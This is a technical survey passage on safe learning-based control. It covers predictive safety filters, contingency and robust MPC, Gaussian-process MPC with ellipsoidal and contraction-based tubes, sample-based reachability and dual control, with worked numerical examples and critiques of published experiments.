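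Many learning controllers do not plan at all. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning, for example, turns the current state directly into an input. A *predictive safety filter* lets such a controller, or *agent*, run on a system with constraints. The agent proposes an input u_L, and the filter finds the nearest input that begins a robust plan to a safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed this approach for linear systems in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*. In the notation of tube MPC, the filter solves:

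choose ũ, x̄₀, ū₀, …, ū_N₋₁
to minimise ‖u_L − ũ‖
so that x̄_i₊₁ = Ax̄_i + Bū_i,
x̄_i ∈ X ⊖ R_∞, ū_i ∈ U ⊖ KR_∞, x̄_N ∈ X_f ⊖ R_∞,
x − x̄₀ ∈ R_∞ and ũ = ū₀ + K(x − x̄₀).

The problem contains no task cost. If a robust plan can start with u_L, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the agent's input unchanged. When the one-state system is at 0.8, the filter passes a proposal of −0.5. A proposal of 0.3 would lead to a predicted state of 1.18, so the filter replaces it with 0.02. The predicted state is then 0.9, and the worst disturbance brings the real state to its limit of 1.

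Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that a controller starting in the terminal set can respect the constraints forever. The set need not be invariant, so the state may leave it along the way. For example, a drone may have a landing routine proven safe from any slow hover above one metre. Landing takes the drone out of that set without breaking a constraint.

With such a terminal set, the filter's optimization problem can become infeasible, so the filter stores its last valid plan. If no new plan exists j steps later, the filter replaces the agent's input with ū_j + K(x − x̄_j) from the stored plan, which keeps the state inside that plan's tube. It returns control to the agent as soon as it finds a new plan. If it finds none for N steps, the state has reached the terminal set, and the set's own controller takes over. If the terminal set meets the usual invariance condition of tube MPC, the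 problem stays feasible and this fallback is unnecessary.

Data can enlarge the region where the agent may operate even though the tube's width stays the same. Every state from which the filter found a plan is safe, and because the problem is convex, every weighted average of such states is also safe. The filter can add all of these states to its terminal set, so later plans can start farther away.

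Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated damped mass on a spring, using a model whose parameters were wrong by 20 percent. They fitted an elliptical tube to 600 measurements. The agent's signal, designed to produce informative data, would have broken the constraints within the first few steps. The filter prevented this and changed the signal only near the edge of the safe set. In a second run, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

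They say the tube is valid with probability 0.97. However, the scenario theorem they cite allows a small share of disturbances to fall outside. With 600 samples and two states, it gives about 98 percent confidence that this share is at most 1.5 percent.

### A filter for nonlinear models

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) extended the filter to nonlinear models learned from data. The filter's tightened constraints allow for a fixed maximum model error, and the plan may pass only through states and inputs where the learned model's error bound is below that maximum. New data do not change the margins, but they allow the planner to use more of the state space. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses the case where the learned model is a probabilistic neural network.

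Suppose each limit has the form a(x) ≤ 1. At step i of the plan, the filter replaces the 1 by 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε(1 + √ρ + … + (√ρ)ⁱ⁻¹).

Here ε sets the margin for one step, and ρ describes how quickly feedback could shrink a deviation. The proof requires such a feedback law to exist, but running the filter doesn't require knowing it. If the filter finds no plan with the full horizon, it searches again with a horizon one step shorter, because following the rest of the old plan with feedback solves that shorter problem.

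Under the theorem, for every ε, the filter keeps the system safe with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how small. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the values in their experiment by random simulation, so the theorem does not certify the controller they tested.

In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180, without going beyond 185. The horizon was 20 steps, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which tightens the limits by 38 percent at the end of the plan. The agent started with a little data from around the hanging position and updated the model after each attempt. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, it reached the upright position without breaking a constraint, whereas the same agent without the filter broke the constraints. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

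In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second planning problem for cases in which the real disturbance exceeds the bound. This problem always has a solution because its constraints are *soft*, meaning that a plan may violate them for a penalty. Its inputs steer the system back toward states from which the original filter works. They demonstrate this recovery in numerical examples.

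### The nearest safe input may be a poor one

The filter minimises the change to the current input without accounting for the later effect on the task. Take the car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and suppose an agent that has not learned to slow down drives it toward a wall at that speed. The filter leaves the agent's input alone until the car is about 40 metres from the wall, then brakes with full force. A planner that penalised hard braking could have started 80 metres away and braked half as hard.

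An agent can learn to avoid such interventions, because its reward depends on what the car actually does. But the filter makes this learning harder. In the one-state system at 0.8, every proposal above 0.02 produces the same input, so the agent cannot learn from the outcome which of those proposals was better. The controller may also *chatter*, switching rapidly between the agent's inputs and corrected ones at the boundary of the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest giving the agent an explicit description of this boundary so that it can stay away from it.

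Fisac and colleagues observed chattering and slow learning on a real quadrotor. At the edge of the safe set, their supervisor applies a precomputed safe action rather than the nearest safe input. They set all the weights of the learning controller to zero, so the quadrotor fell at first. The supervisor, which allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 1.5 metres per second squared, commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. For several seconds, the supervisor and the learning controller alternated control near the ground. The interventions slowed learning because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands, which the supervisor kept replacing. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could climb. After 60 seconds it roughly followed a reference that alternated between heights of 0.1 and 1.5 metres. The quadrotor never crashed.

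### Two plans that share their first input

One reply to the objection is to plan for the task and for safety together. Aswani and colleagues do this with a single sequence of inputs, so the same plan must optimize predicted performance and satisfy all the robust constraints. If the terminal set is standstill, for example, the planner computes the car's predicted performance from a trajectory that ends in a stop, although the car will usually keep driving.

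*Contingency MPC* optimises two input sequences instead. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) used one sequence for normal driving and another to avoid a possible hazard. The two sequences must share the first input but can differ after that. They tested the method on a full-size automated road vehicle, using an obstacle that suddenly appeared.

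*A Contingency Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Learning* (Geurts, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to learned models. The performance plan uses the learned model, and the robust plan uses the nominal model with tightened constraints. Both plans start from the same predicted state and share the same first input. The controller discards the rest of both plans, so safety requires only that the first input begins a robust plan. The two plans together determine each input, which avoids switching between a learning controller and a backup. Koller and colleagues link a performance plan to a safe plan in a similar way, but also use the learned model in the safety constraints.

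Geurts and colleagues prove that the joint problem stays feasible whenever the robust planner alone would, provided that the learned correction lies in W and the state limits on the performance plan are at least as loose as those on the robust plan. These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose the one-state system is at 1, inputs cannot exceed 0.2 in size and the horizon is one step. Only an input of −0.2 brings the nominal state down to its limit of 0.9. If the latest learned model predicts a disturbance of +0.05, that input takes the performance plan to 0.95. The conditions allow the performance plan to have a limit of 0.9 too, and then no input meets the limits of both plans.

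A second version of the method avoids this problem by making the state limits on the performance plan soft. Feasibility then depends only on the robust planner, whatever the learned model predicts. In a simulation of an automated car merging into a lane, contingency MPC performed better than robust MPC alone and kept the safety guarantee that MPC with only a Gaussian process model lacked. But the first input must still begin a plan that is robust to every disturbance in W, so the method removes only the caution that comes from using a single plan for both performance and safety.

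### Robust MPC as the agent's policy

The agent can also learn to choose good inputs within the constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) uses a robust planning problem as the agent's policy, in place of a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the problem's parameters θ to reduce the cost observed on the real system. Every input the agent evaluates comes from a robust plan, so no separate filter has to correct it. In the car example, the agent could learn a cost function that makes the car brake early.

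An unrestricted update of θ could make the policy unsafe, because θ also determines the disturbance set. Zanon and Gros therefore allow only updates for which every recorded transition remains possible under the model. With a linear model, the disturbance set must contain all past residuals. If the set is convex, it only has to contain the corners of the residuals' convex hull, so the controller can discard the other residuals. For a system with one state, the controller needs to store only the smallest and largest residuals.

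This makes the safety constraints depend on learning again. As a result, without further assumptions, finite data cannot guarantee that any set smaller than the whole state space contains every future transition, which Zanon and Gros describe as a fundamental limitation. The set can also grow and risk making the problem infeasible, as can other sets fitted to residuals. They tested the method in two simulations.

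### Checking the bound during operation

Fisac and colleagues learn the disturbance bound and check it while the system runs. They calculate the safe set by *reachability analysis*, which treats the disturbance as an opponent trying to break the constraints. For each state on a grid, they compute the distance from the constraint boundary that the controller can guarantee to maintain for all future time. This distance is the state's *safety value*, and the safe set contains all states where it is at least zero. The grid restricts the method to systems with few state variables.

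While the safety value is positive, the agent may apply any input. When it reaches zero, the supervisor applies the action that raises the safety value fastest against the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues note that a smaller correction would be enough in theory, but they prefer the extra margin in case the model is wrong.

A Gaussian process supplies the disturbance bound as a 95 percent interval at each state. These intervals do not ensure that the bound holds at every state at once, but safety does not require this. To leave the safe set, the system must cross every surface of equal safety value between its current value and zero. If the bound is correct everywhere on one of these surfaces, the safe action can keep the system from crossing it.

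Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes. Between updates, the supervisor uses new measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound in use. Suppose the bound is 1.96 standard deviations on either side of a predicted mean of zero, which gives a probability of 95 percent. If new measurements move the mean by 1.5 standard deviations, the probability drops to 68 percent. The supervisor takes over when the probability falls below a chosen threshold, even if the state is well inside the safe set.

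This check covers only the current state. Fisac and colleagues also derive a test for surfaces of equal safety value, which would limit the probability of ever breaking a constraint. This test requires computing the joint probability that the bound holds at many states, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time.

They tested the check in flight. In one experiment, the quadrotor replaced its initial bound of 1.5 metres per second squared with one learned from 10 seconds of data. The data did not yet describe the disturbance accurately, so the new safe set was too large. The supervisor detected measurements close to the edge of the bound and repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, a second update produced a smaller safe set, and the supervisor made no further interventions of this kind.

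In another experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds of flight. The supervisor's fixed bound of 2 metres per second squared did not account for the fan. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With it, the supervisor detected the unexpected airflow and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. This worked because climbing took the quadrotor out of the airflow. If the disturbance had been equally strong at every height, the quadrotor would have had no calmer region to move to, and the supervisor would still have computed its safe action with the wrong bound.

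## Predicting several steps ahead with the learned model inside the safety constraints

A controller that bases its safety constraints on a fixed disturbance set stays equally cautious no matter how much flight data it collects. Data can make it less cautious only if the constraints use the learned model, and the planner must then predict with that model over the whole horizon.

A Gaussian process (GP) bounds the model error at one state and input at a time. This is enough for the first step of a plan, because the controller has just measured the state. After that step, the state could be anywhere in a small set, and both the GP's mean μ and its standard deviation σ vary across the set. The planner must find a new set that contains every state reachable from any point in the old one, repeat this for each later step, and start again whenever the optimiser changes the inputs. Scampicchio and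 colleagues list this multi-step prediction as one of three main challenges in GP-based MPC, along with the computation needed for large data sets and proving that the controller satisfies its constraints while running.

### Treating the state as Gaussian

The cheapest approach is to assume that the state has a Gaussian distribution at every step, so that the planner tracks only a mean and a covariance. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, built a controller on this assumption. For a one-state system x⁺ = ax + bu + g(x) + noise with feedback gain K, the variance s² of the state follows

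(s⁺)² = (a + bK + μ′)²·s² + σ² + σ_w²,

where μ′ is the slope of the GP's mean and σ_w² is the variance of the noise. The planner keeps the mean a chosen number of standard deviations inside each limit. With two standard deviations, the state has a 2.28 percent chance of crossing a given limit at a given step.

This formula replaces the GP with a linear approximation around the mean state. A simpler version leaves out μ′, which ignores the correlation between the state and the learned correction. A more elaborate version, *moment matching*, computes the exact mean and variance of the GP's output for a Gaussian input, which is possible for the squared-exponential kernel. In a one-step test by Hewing and colleagues, the linear approximation and moment matching gave similar predictions. The version without μ′ was very conservative, but would have been overconfident if μ′ had the opposite sign.

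None of the versions comes with a proof that the constraints hold. The real distribution isn't Gaussian after one nonlinear step, so the chance of crossing a limit may be higher than 2.28 percent even if the predicted mean and variance are exactly right. The problem also has no terminal set, so there may be no feasible plan at the next step.

The formula also adds the GP's variance at each step, as if the errors at successive steps were independent. But g is a fixed function, so the GP's error at a given point is the same each time. Suppose x⁺ = x + u + g, and the GP's error is a constant with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 25 steps without feedback, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.25. The formula gives 0.05, because independent errors would mostly cancel.

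Hewing and colleagues gave up strict guarantees because the strict methods they knew of were typically very conservative and slow. They simulated an underwater vehicle that had to change its pitch angle without falling more than 10 degrees below the target. Their cautious GP-based controller started with no data about the water's nonlinear friction and learned as the vehicle moved. A linear MPC without the GP broke the pitch limit on both climbs, and the cautious controller did better, especially at respecting that limit. They also raced miniature cars, computing a new plan every 20 milliseconds. To reduce computation time, they used a sparse GP and placed its representative inputs along the previous plan, where the next plan is likely to run. This controller improved both lap performance and safety over one that used only the nominal model.

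### Enclosing every possible state in an ellipsoid

Koller and colleagues replace the Gaussian distribution with a set that is guaranteed to contain the state if the GP's error bound holds. They describe the possible states at each step by an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, which contains every x with (x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1. The plan starts from the measured state, a single point.

To predict one step, the planner linearises the known model h at the centre. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, here with centre h(p, u) + μ(p, u) and shape matrix (A + BK)Q(A + BK)ᵀ. The planner then bounds everything that this linear prediction leaves out. If l is the greatest distance from the centre to any state in the ellipsoid, including the change in input that the feedback makes there, the error in each coordinate is at most

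βσ(p, u) + L_g·l + ½·L_h·l².

The first term is the GP's error at the centre. The second allows for the change in g between the centre and the edge, using L_g, a Lipschitz constant of g. The third covers the error from linearising h, using L_h, a bound on how fast the slope of h can change.

These errors form a box. The planner encloses the box in an ellipsoid, and then encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third, because that sum is generally not an ellipsoid. Each enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach. In six dimensions, for example, the smallest ellipsoid around a box is 2.4 times as wide as the box along each axis. But ellipsoids make the safety check simple, because an ellipsoid satisfies a limit aᵀx ≤ c exactly when aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ c.

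The last ellipsoid must lie inside a safe set that has its own backup controller. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller follows its last valid one, as in the safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger. The old plan remains safe even though the GP has changed, because the error bound holds for all successive data sets at once. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a constraint. The proof covers systems without outside disturbances, where x⁺ equals h + g exactly and only the measurements are noisy.

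### Why the ellipsoids grow

The weakness of the method already appears in one dimension, where an ellipsoid is an interval of half-width r. Take the system x⁺ = 1.1x + u + g(x) with the feedback gain K = −0.6, so that the known part halves each deviation. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.6 and its GP error at the centre is at most b, the half-width follows

r⁺ = (0.5 + 0.6)·r + b.

At each step, the bound grows by 10 percent plus the new error b. With b = 0.02, it reaches 0.32 after ten steps and exceeds 1 after nineteen, so it no longer fits within the limits |x| ≤ 1.

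The real deviations may be much smaller than the planner's bounds. If the slope of g is −0.3 wherever the plan goes, the real closed loop multiplies each deviation by 0.2, and no deviation exceeds 0.025. The Lipschitz constant must cover the steepest slope anywhere in the allowed region, and it does not include the slope's sign. The planner therefore adds the effect of g to the deviation even where g reduces it.

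Koller and colleagues also give a version that linearises the GP's mean. In the example, the factor 0.5 + 0.6 becomes |0.5 + μ′| + βL_σ, where L_σ limits how fast the standard deviation σ changes, and a smaller term proportional to r² accounts for the curvature of the mean. With μ′ = −0.3, the factor is 0.2 + βL_σ. This version needs Lipschitz constants only for functions the engineer knows, but σ can rise steeply next to a measurement. In the earlier one-measurement example, σ rose from 0.172 to 0.445 over about a third of a length scale. If the length scale is 1 and β is 2, βL_σ is at least 1.7, so the factor is at least 1.9 and the bound grows even faster than it did with the original factor of 1.1.

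Koller and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to show how this growth limits the horizon. In each of 300 rounds, the controller looked for the most uncertain state and input from which it could still plan a safe return to a region around the upright position. They then reset the pendulum to that state and took a measurement. With a one-step horizon, the controller could go only one step outside the safe region, and it soon stopped learning much. It collected the most information with a four-step horizon. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was at first too large to fit into the safe region unless the plan was cautious. A four-step horizon was also best when the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon as the model improves.

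### What the safety plan added on the cart-pole

A second simulation compared the method with cautious MPC. A cart balancing a pole had to travel from position −2 to position 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3, without letting the pole fall to the floor. Both controllers planned 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead for performance, using the Gaussian approximation. The safe controller also used ellipsoids to make a two-step safety plan, whose first input had to match that of the performance plan. Each setting ran for eight episodes of 50 steps, with six repetitions, and the GP was updated between episodes.

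| Steps in the performance plan | Failures, cautious MPC | Cost, cautious MPC | Failures, with safety plan | Cost, with safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The costs are for the last episode and count only successful runs, which makes cautious MPC look better than it is. At 15 steps, the safety plan prevented all failures and increased the cost by 7 percent. At 5 and 10 steps, it made the controller much worse at its task. Without a separate performance plan, the controller found no reasonable strategy, because the safety plan covered too few steps to show the benefit of moving toward the target.

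The table does not isolate the effect of the ellipsoids. Koller and colleagues attribute cautious MPC's failures at 15 steps to the solver, which often found no feasible plan. Cautious MPC had no stored plan to fall back on, and one might have prevented some of those crashes even with the Gaussian approximation. The safe controller also used a backup controller derived from a linearisation of the true system, which an engineer would not know. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 by hand, so the zeros in the table are experimental results that the theorem does not guarantee.

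### Choosing a distance in which deviations shrink

In the one-state example, a stronger gain would have stopped the growth. With K = −1.1, the known part cancels each deviation, the factor falls from 1.1 to 0.6, and the half-width tends to 0.05. With several states, a controller usually cannot cancel a deviation in one step, and how it measures distance starts to matter.

In the system x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, every trajectory tends to zero, but the ordinary distance from zero can grow by 21 percent in a single step because x₂ feeds into x₁. A planner that encloses the state in balls must allow for this growth at every step, so its balls grow without limit. If x₂ is multiplied by four before the distance is computed, the distance shrinks by at least 36 percent at every step. Dubied and colleagues criticise earlier GP methods that predict balls or boxes because they often produce exponentially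 growing sets even for stable linear systems.

They use a *contraction metric*, which extends the idea to nonlinear systems. The weights may vary with the state, and the distance V(x, z) between two states is the length of the shortest path between them under those weights. A matching feedback law makes neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least ρ. The engineer computes the weights and the feedback law before the controller runs by solving matrix inequalities. For some systems, these inequalities have no solution within the chosen family of weights, so the method cannot be applied.

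With the metric in place, the tube at each moment consists of all states x with V(x, z) ≤ δ, where z is the nominal state. Only the number δ changes along the plan. In continuous time its rate of change is

δ′ = −(ρ − L_G)·δ + G_M·w(z) + E_M.

Here w(z) is the GP's error bound at the nominal state, usually βσ(z), and G_M converts it into the new distance. E_M is the largest effect of outside disturbances. L_G accounts for the change in g between the nominal state and the real one, so the planner needs to evaluate the GP only at the nominal state, not across the tube.

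If ρ exceeds L_G and the last two terms are bounded, δ stays bounded over any horizon. With ρ = 2 and L_G = 0.5 per second, a GP error of 0.24 and outside disturbances of 0.06, δ tends to 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. If data halve the GP's error, δ tends to 0.12. If L_G were 2.5, δ would grow exponentially, as in the one-state example. The metric gives the engineer a systematic way to look for a feedback law and a distance that make ρ exceed L_G, though a steep unknown function remains a problem.

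The bound may still be looser than necessary because Dubied and colleagues account for the slope of g twice. They require the feedback to contract for every slope g might have, and then subtract L_G from ρ to cover the same slope.

Each limit on the state and input tightens in proportion to δ. The planner carries one extra number per step, whereas a symmetric shape matrix for a six-state system has 21 distinct entries. The planner also avoids the linearisation errors that accumulate in Koller's ellipsoids. The simplest terminal condition requires the plan to end at rest at the target, with a tube that has stopped growing and stays within the limits. The shifted old plan then always has a tube at least as narrow as before, so the planning problem stays feasible at every later step with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance that the GP's bound fails.

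### Updating the model without losing the plan

Updating the GP with data gathered during the flight can invalidate this argument. The new error interval may extend beyond the old one, as with the parameter estimates discussed earlier, and intersecting the two intervals fixes that. But the update also changes the GP's mean, which the old plan used to predict its nominal trajectory. With the new mean, the same inputs produce a different nominal trajectory, which may violate a tightened limit.

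Dubied and colleagues therefore keep several GPs and let the planner choose a weighted combination of their means as its nominal model. The planner can always reuse the old combination, so the old plan also remains available. If a combination predicts ḡ, its error bound is the distance from ḡ to the farther end of the intersected interval.

Suppose that at some state the old GP predicts 0.30 ± 0.20 and the new one 0.45 ± 0.15. The true value lies in both intervals, so it is between 0.30 and 0.50. The old mean is still wrong by at most 0.20, so the error bound for the old plan has not grown. The new mean is wrong by at most 0.15. Weighting the old mean by one third and the new one by two thirds gives 0.40, which is wrong by at most 0.10. The optimiser can use this smaller bound to narrow the tube, and it can choose different weights at different points of the plan.

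To limit computation, the controller drops any GP that has zero weight in the latest plan and does not determine the error bound anywhere along it. Earlier methods had no way to do this. Dubied and colleagues note, for example, that the method of Maiworm and colleagues needs an extra feasibility check with each model update. It plans without tubes and relies on ordinary MPC's natural tolerance of small errors, so it is simpler but may work only from a smaller region of starting states.

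### A simulated quadrotor over a hill

Dubied and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated six-state quadrotor flying over a hill in a vertical plane. The unknown function was the ground effect. The GP started with 52 measurements, few of them near the hill, and the planner looked 7.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.15 seconds. Koller's ellipsoids diverged about one second into the horizon, whereas the contraction-based tube stayed bounded.

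Learning during the flight reduced the tracking cost by 9 percent and the time to reach the terminal set by 6 percent, compared with the same controller using only the initial data. These gains are modest and come from a single flight task. One pass over the hill adds at most 35 measurements, and the drone is past the hill by the time it has collected most of them.

The computing times given earlier for this controller, 51 milliseconds without online learning and 89 with it, are for one solver iteration. A controller that must act every 150 milliseconds could therefore complete two iterations without online learning or one with it, while the simulation allowed up to 50 per plan. Fifty iterations would take 2.6 and 4.5 seconds, respectively. Computing the contraction metric and its constants took 5.5 minutes, but only once, before the flight.

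The simulation also relied on information that an engineer would have to obtain some other way in practice. Dubied and colleagues set β to 3 instead of deriving it from a norm bound, and they took the limits on the slope of g from the true function. An engineer who guessed looser limits would get a larger L_G, which could make the tube much wider or let it grow without bound.

### Simulating many possible systems

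The ellipsoids and the contraction-based tube are both conservative for another reason. At every step they allow the model error to take its worst value regardless of earlier steps, although g is the same function throughout. For example, suppose x⁺ = −x + g, where g is an unknown constant between −0.1 and 0.1 and the state starts at zero. The true state alternates between g and zero, so its magnitude never exceeds 0.1. A method that encloses one step at a time must allow g to be 0.1 at one step and −0.1 at the next, so its interval grows by 0.1 on each side per step and reaches [−1, 1] after ten steps.

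Cautious MPC also ignores that g stays the same from step to step. This can make its predictions too narrow, because it treats the errors as independent, and independent errors partly cancel. In a method that plans for the worst case, ignoring this can only make the predicted set too large, which is safe but restricts the controller more than necessary.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids the waste by drawing complete functions from the GP. Each function is one possible version of g, and the computer simulates the whole plan with that same version. In the example, every simulated trajectory would stay within 0.1 of zero. A function has infinitely many values, so the computer draws only those it needs. It draws a value at the first state, then conditions the next draw on that value as if it had been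 measured.

A finite number of draws will almost certainly miss the exact g. Prajapat and colleagues prove instead that, with enough draws, at least one lies within a chosen tolerance ε of g everywhere. The chance that a single draw comes this close is at least e^−(C + φ), where C grows with the distance between g and the GP's mean, and φ grows as ε shrinks. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, they need

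N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C + φ))

draws. For δ = 0.01 and C + φ = 5, this is 784. If C + φ is 10, it is about 117,000, and at 15 it is about 17 million.

Nobody knows which draw is the close one, so the plan must be safe for all of them. Around each simulated trajectory the planner adds a ball that covers ε and the outside noise, which must have a known bound. The ball's radius after k steps is proportional to

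(ε + w̄)·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹),

where w̄ bounds the noise and L is a Lipschitz constant of the whole dynamics. This is again a step-by-step bound, and it grows exponentially if L exceeds 1. But it starts from ε, which more draws can reduce, and not from the GP's full uncertainty. The outside noise gets no such benefit.

The guarantee requires the same norm bound on g as the GP error bounds, since C depends on that bound. It does not assume that g is a random draw from the GP, whereas scenario methods assume that the samples and the true function come from the same distribution.

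### Discarding the draws that the data refute

To ensure recursive feasibility, Prajapat and colleagues discard draws that predicted the last step badly. After the system moves, the planner simulates every draw again from the newly measured state. If that state is far from what a draw predicted, the draw's shifted plan may cross a limit. Suppose the close draw can be wrong by at most 0.01 in one step, including noise. A draw that predicted 0.50 when the system arrived at 0.53 is wrong by 0.03, so it cannot be the close one.

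A similar test applies to each later step of the plan, with tolerances that the close draw always meets. The constraint margins shrink by exactly these tolerances as each planned state comes one step nearer, so the old plan remains feasible for all the remaining draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the close draw is never discarded, the planning problem stays feasible and the constraints hold.

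The set of draws can only shrink during the run, because new measurements rule out poor draws but the GP is not updated to produce better ones. Dubied and colleagues point out that the method cannot guarantee feasibility if the GP changes during operation.

### How many draws the guarantee takes

The number of draws rises steeply as ε falls. For the squared-exponential kernel, it grows at most like exp(c·(ln 1/ε)^(1+d)), where d is the number of inputs to the GP and c is a constant. For rougher functions, which engineers often model with a *Matérn* kernel, the exponent grows much faster, as a power of 1/ε. If g has several outputs, their contributions to C + φ add up. Both published examples use d = 2.

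In the first example, a simulated car made an evasive lane change, and the GP had to learn how heading and steering angle affect the car's motion from 45 noise-free measurements. Prajapat and colleagues predicted 51 steps, or about three seconds, with 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws. The predicted set became tighter as the number of draws increased, and with enough draws it fitted inside the track. Koller's ellipsoids became extremely large within 14 steps, and soon after that too large to compute with. However, the prediction was for one given input sequence, found by optimising with the true dynamics. A planner would have to repeat the prediction for every sequence it considers.

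The noise bound in this example was one millionth. L was 1.0016 in a suitably weighted distance, so the ball after 51 steps was about 53 times its size after one step. A noise bound of 0.01 would therefore add more than 0.5 to the final radius in that distance, and making more draws would not reduce this amount.

In the second example, the full controller ran on a simulated pendulum with 36 initial measurements. Seventy draws were enough for a tolerance of 0.002 and a safety probability of 99.9 percent, and the controller brought the pendulum upright without breaking a constraint. Prajapat and colleagues estimated the probability on which φ depends by counting how many trial draws stayed within the tolerance, so the figure of 70 has some sampling error. Feedback reduced L to 0.96, which keeps the balls below 25 times their initial size over any horizon.

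With sampling run in parallel on a graphics processor, one solver iteration took 105 milliseconds on average. The controller performed only one iteration per time step, but the time step was 15 milliseconds, so it would have had to run seven times as fast to control a real pendulum at that rate.

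## Choosing actions that reduce the uncertainty

A controller that plans only for its task and constraints may learn very little, because its only data is what the task produces. Take the system x⁺ = x + bu + w, with |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1. The true value of b is 1, but the engineer knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. As in the earlier set-membership example, small inputs give little information. An observation with input u confines b to an interval of width 0.2/|u|, and holding the state near zero takes inputs of at most about 0.1. Unless the noise is large, the controller learns nothing about b.

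This becomes a problem when a task requires a large move. From zero, the largest input that is safe for every possible b is 0.6, because 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1. Applying that input once would narrow b to an interval no wider than 0.33. If the interval were [0.83, 1.17], the largest safe input would rise to 0.77. With an exact value of b, the largest safe input would be 0.9.

An input moves the system and also determines how much can be learned from the next measurement. Control engineers call this the *dual effect*. *Dual control* means choosing inputs with both consequences in mind. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to a 1961 paper by Feldbaum.

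### Adding a reward for information

The simplest approach adds a reward for information to the planner's objective. If the model is a Gaussian process, the reward can be the predicted standard deviation along the plan, which draws the system toward uncertain states. If the model has unknown parameters, the reward can be the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly future measurements depend on those parameters.

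*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) separates this reward from the safety constraints. One optimisation computes a safe tube and leaves part of the input range free for exploration. A second then finds the most informative inputs that keep the predicted states inside the tube.

If the reward for reducing uncertainty is added to the task's objective, the engineer must choose its weight. Naveed and colleagues tried three weights on a simulated race car with unknown tyre friction. The lap times were 80.4, 77.9 and 81.6 seconds, while a controller that learned only from ordinary driving took 77.1 seconds. Ordinary driving had already narrowed the range of possible friction values by more than 99 percent, but the weighted controllers spent over 70 seconds of each lap on informative manoeuvres.

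### Inputs varied enough to identify every parameter

Another approach is to enforce persistent excitation, one of the conditions under which set-membership estimation finds the true parameters. Let Φ_k be the matrix that converts a change in the parameters into the resulting change in the next state at step k. The data meet this condition if, for some ε > 0 and every window of N steps,

Φ_tᵀΦ_t + … + Φ_t₊N₋₁ᵀΦ_t₊N₋₁ ⪰ εI.

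This means that every change in the parameters has a visible effect somewhere in the window.

Feedback can violate this condition even when the system moves a lot. Suppose x⁺ = ax + bu + w and the controller always applies u = −0.6x. Then x⁺ = (a − 0.6b)x + w, so the data determine only a − 0.6b. The pairs a = 1.1, b = 1 and a = 1.4, b = 1.5 both give 0.5, so no amount of data collected under this feedback is enough to distinguish them. Adding a small random signal to the input makes it possible to distinguish them.

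In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Persistent Excitation Conditions*, Lu and Cannon (2022) add an excitation signal to the terminal controller in robust MPC for linear systems and require each plan to provide enough excitation on average. Their controller remains recursively feasible, and they prove that the parameter set shrinks to the true value with probability 1. The proof needs a tight noise bound, which they concede may be hard to verify. The earlier *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* puts a weighted excitation condition in the cost function, which encourages excitation without enforcing it.

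Persistent excitation also doesn't distinguish the parameters that matter for the task from those that don't. For example, a drone cruising at altitude would have to keep returning to the ground to refine its estimate of ground effect. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) therefore calls persistent excitation an indirect proxy for reducing the uncertainty that affects the task.

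### Forecasting how far the set will shrink

A planner can instead calculate how much uncertainty a plan could leave. In the opening example, two values b and b′ can both explain an observation only if |u(b − b′)| ≤ 0.2. The planner can therefore calculate before acting that an input of 0.6 will leave an interval of possible values no wider than 0.33, whatever the noise, although it can't predict where the interval will lie.

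*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) uses a prediction of this kind to compute the worst-case cost after learning. Minimising that cost directs exploration toward the parameters that most affect performance, so the planner needs no separate reward for information. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes the exact set-membership update in the planning problem while still guaranteeing constraint satisfaction and recursive feasibility. Both methods are for linear systems.

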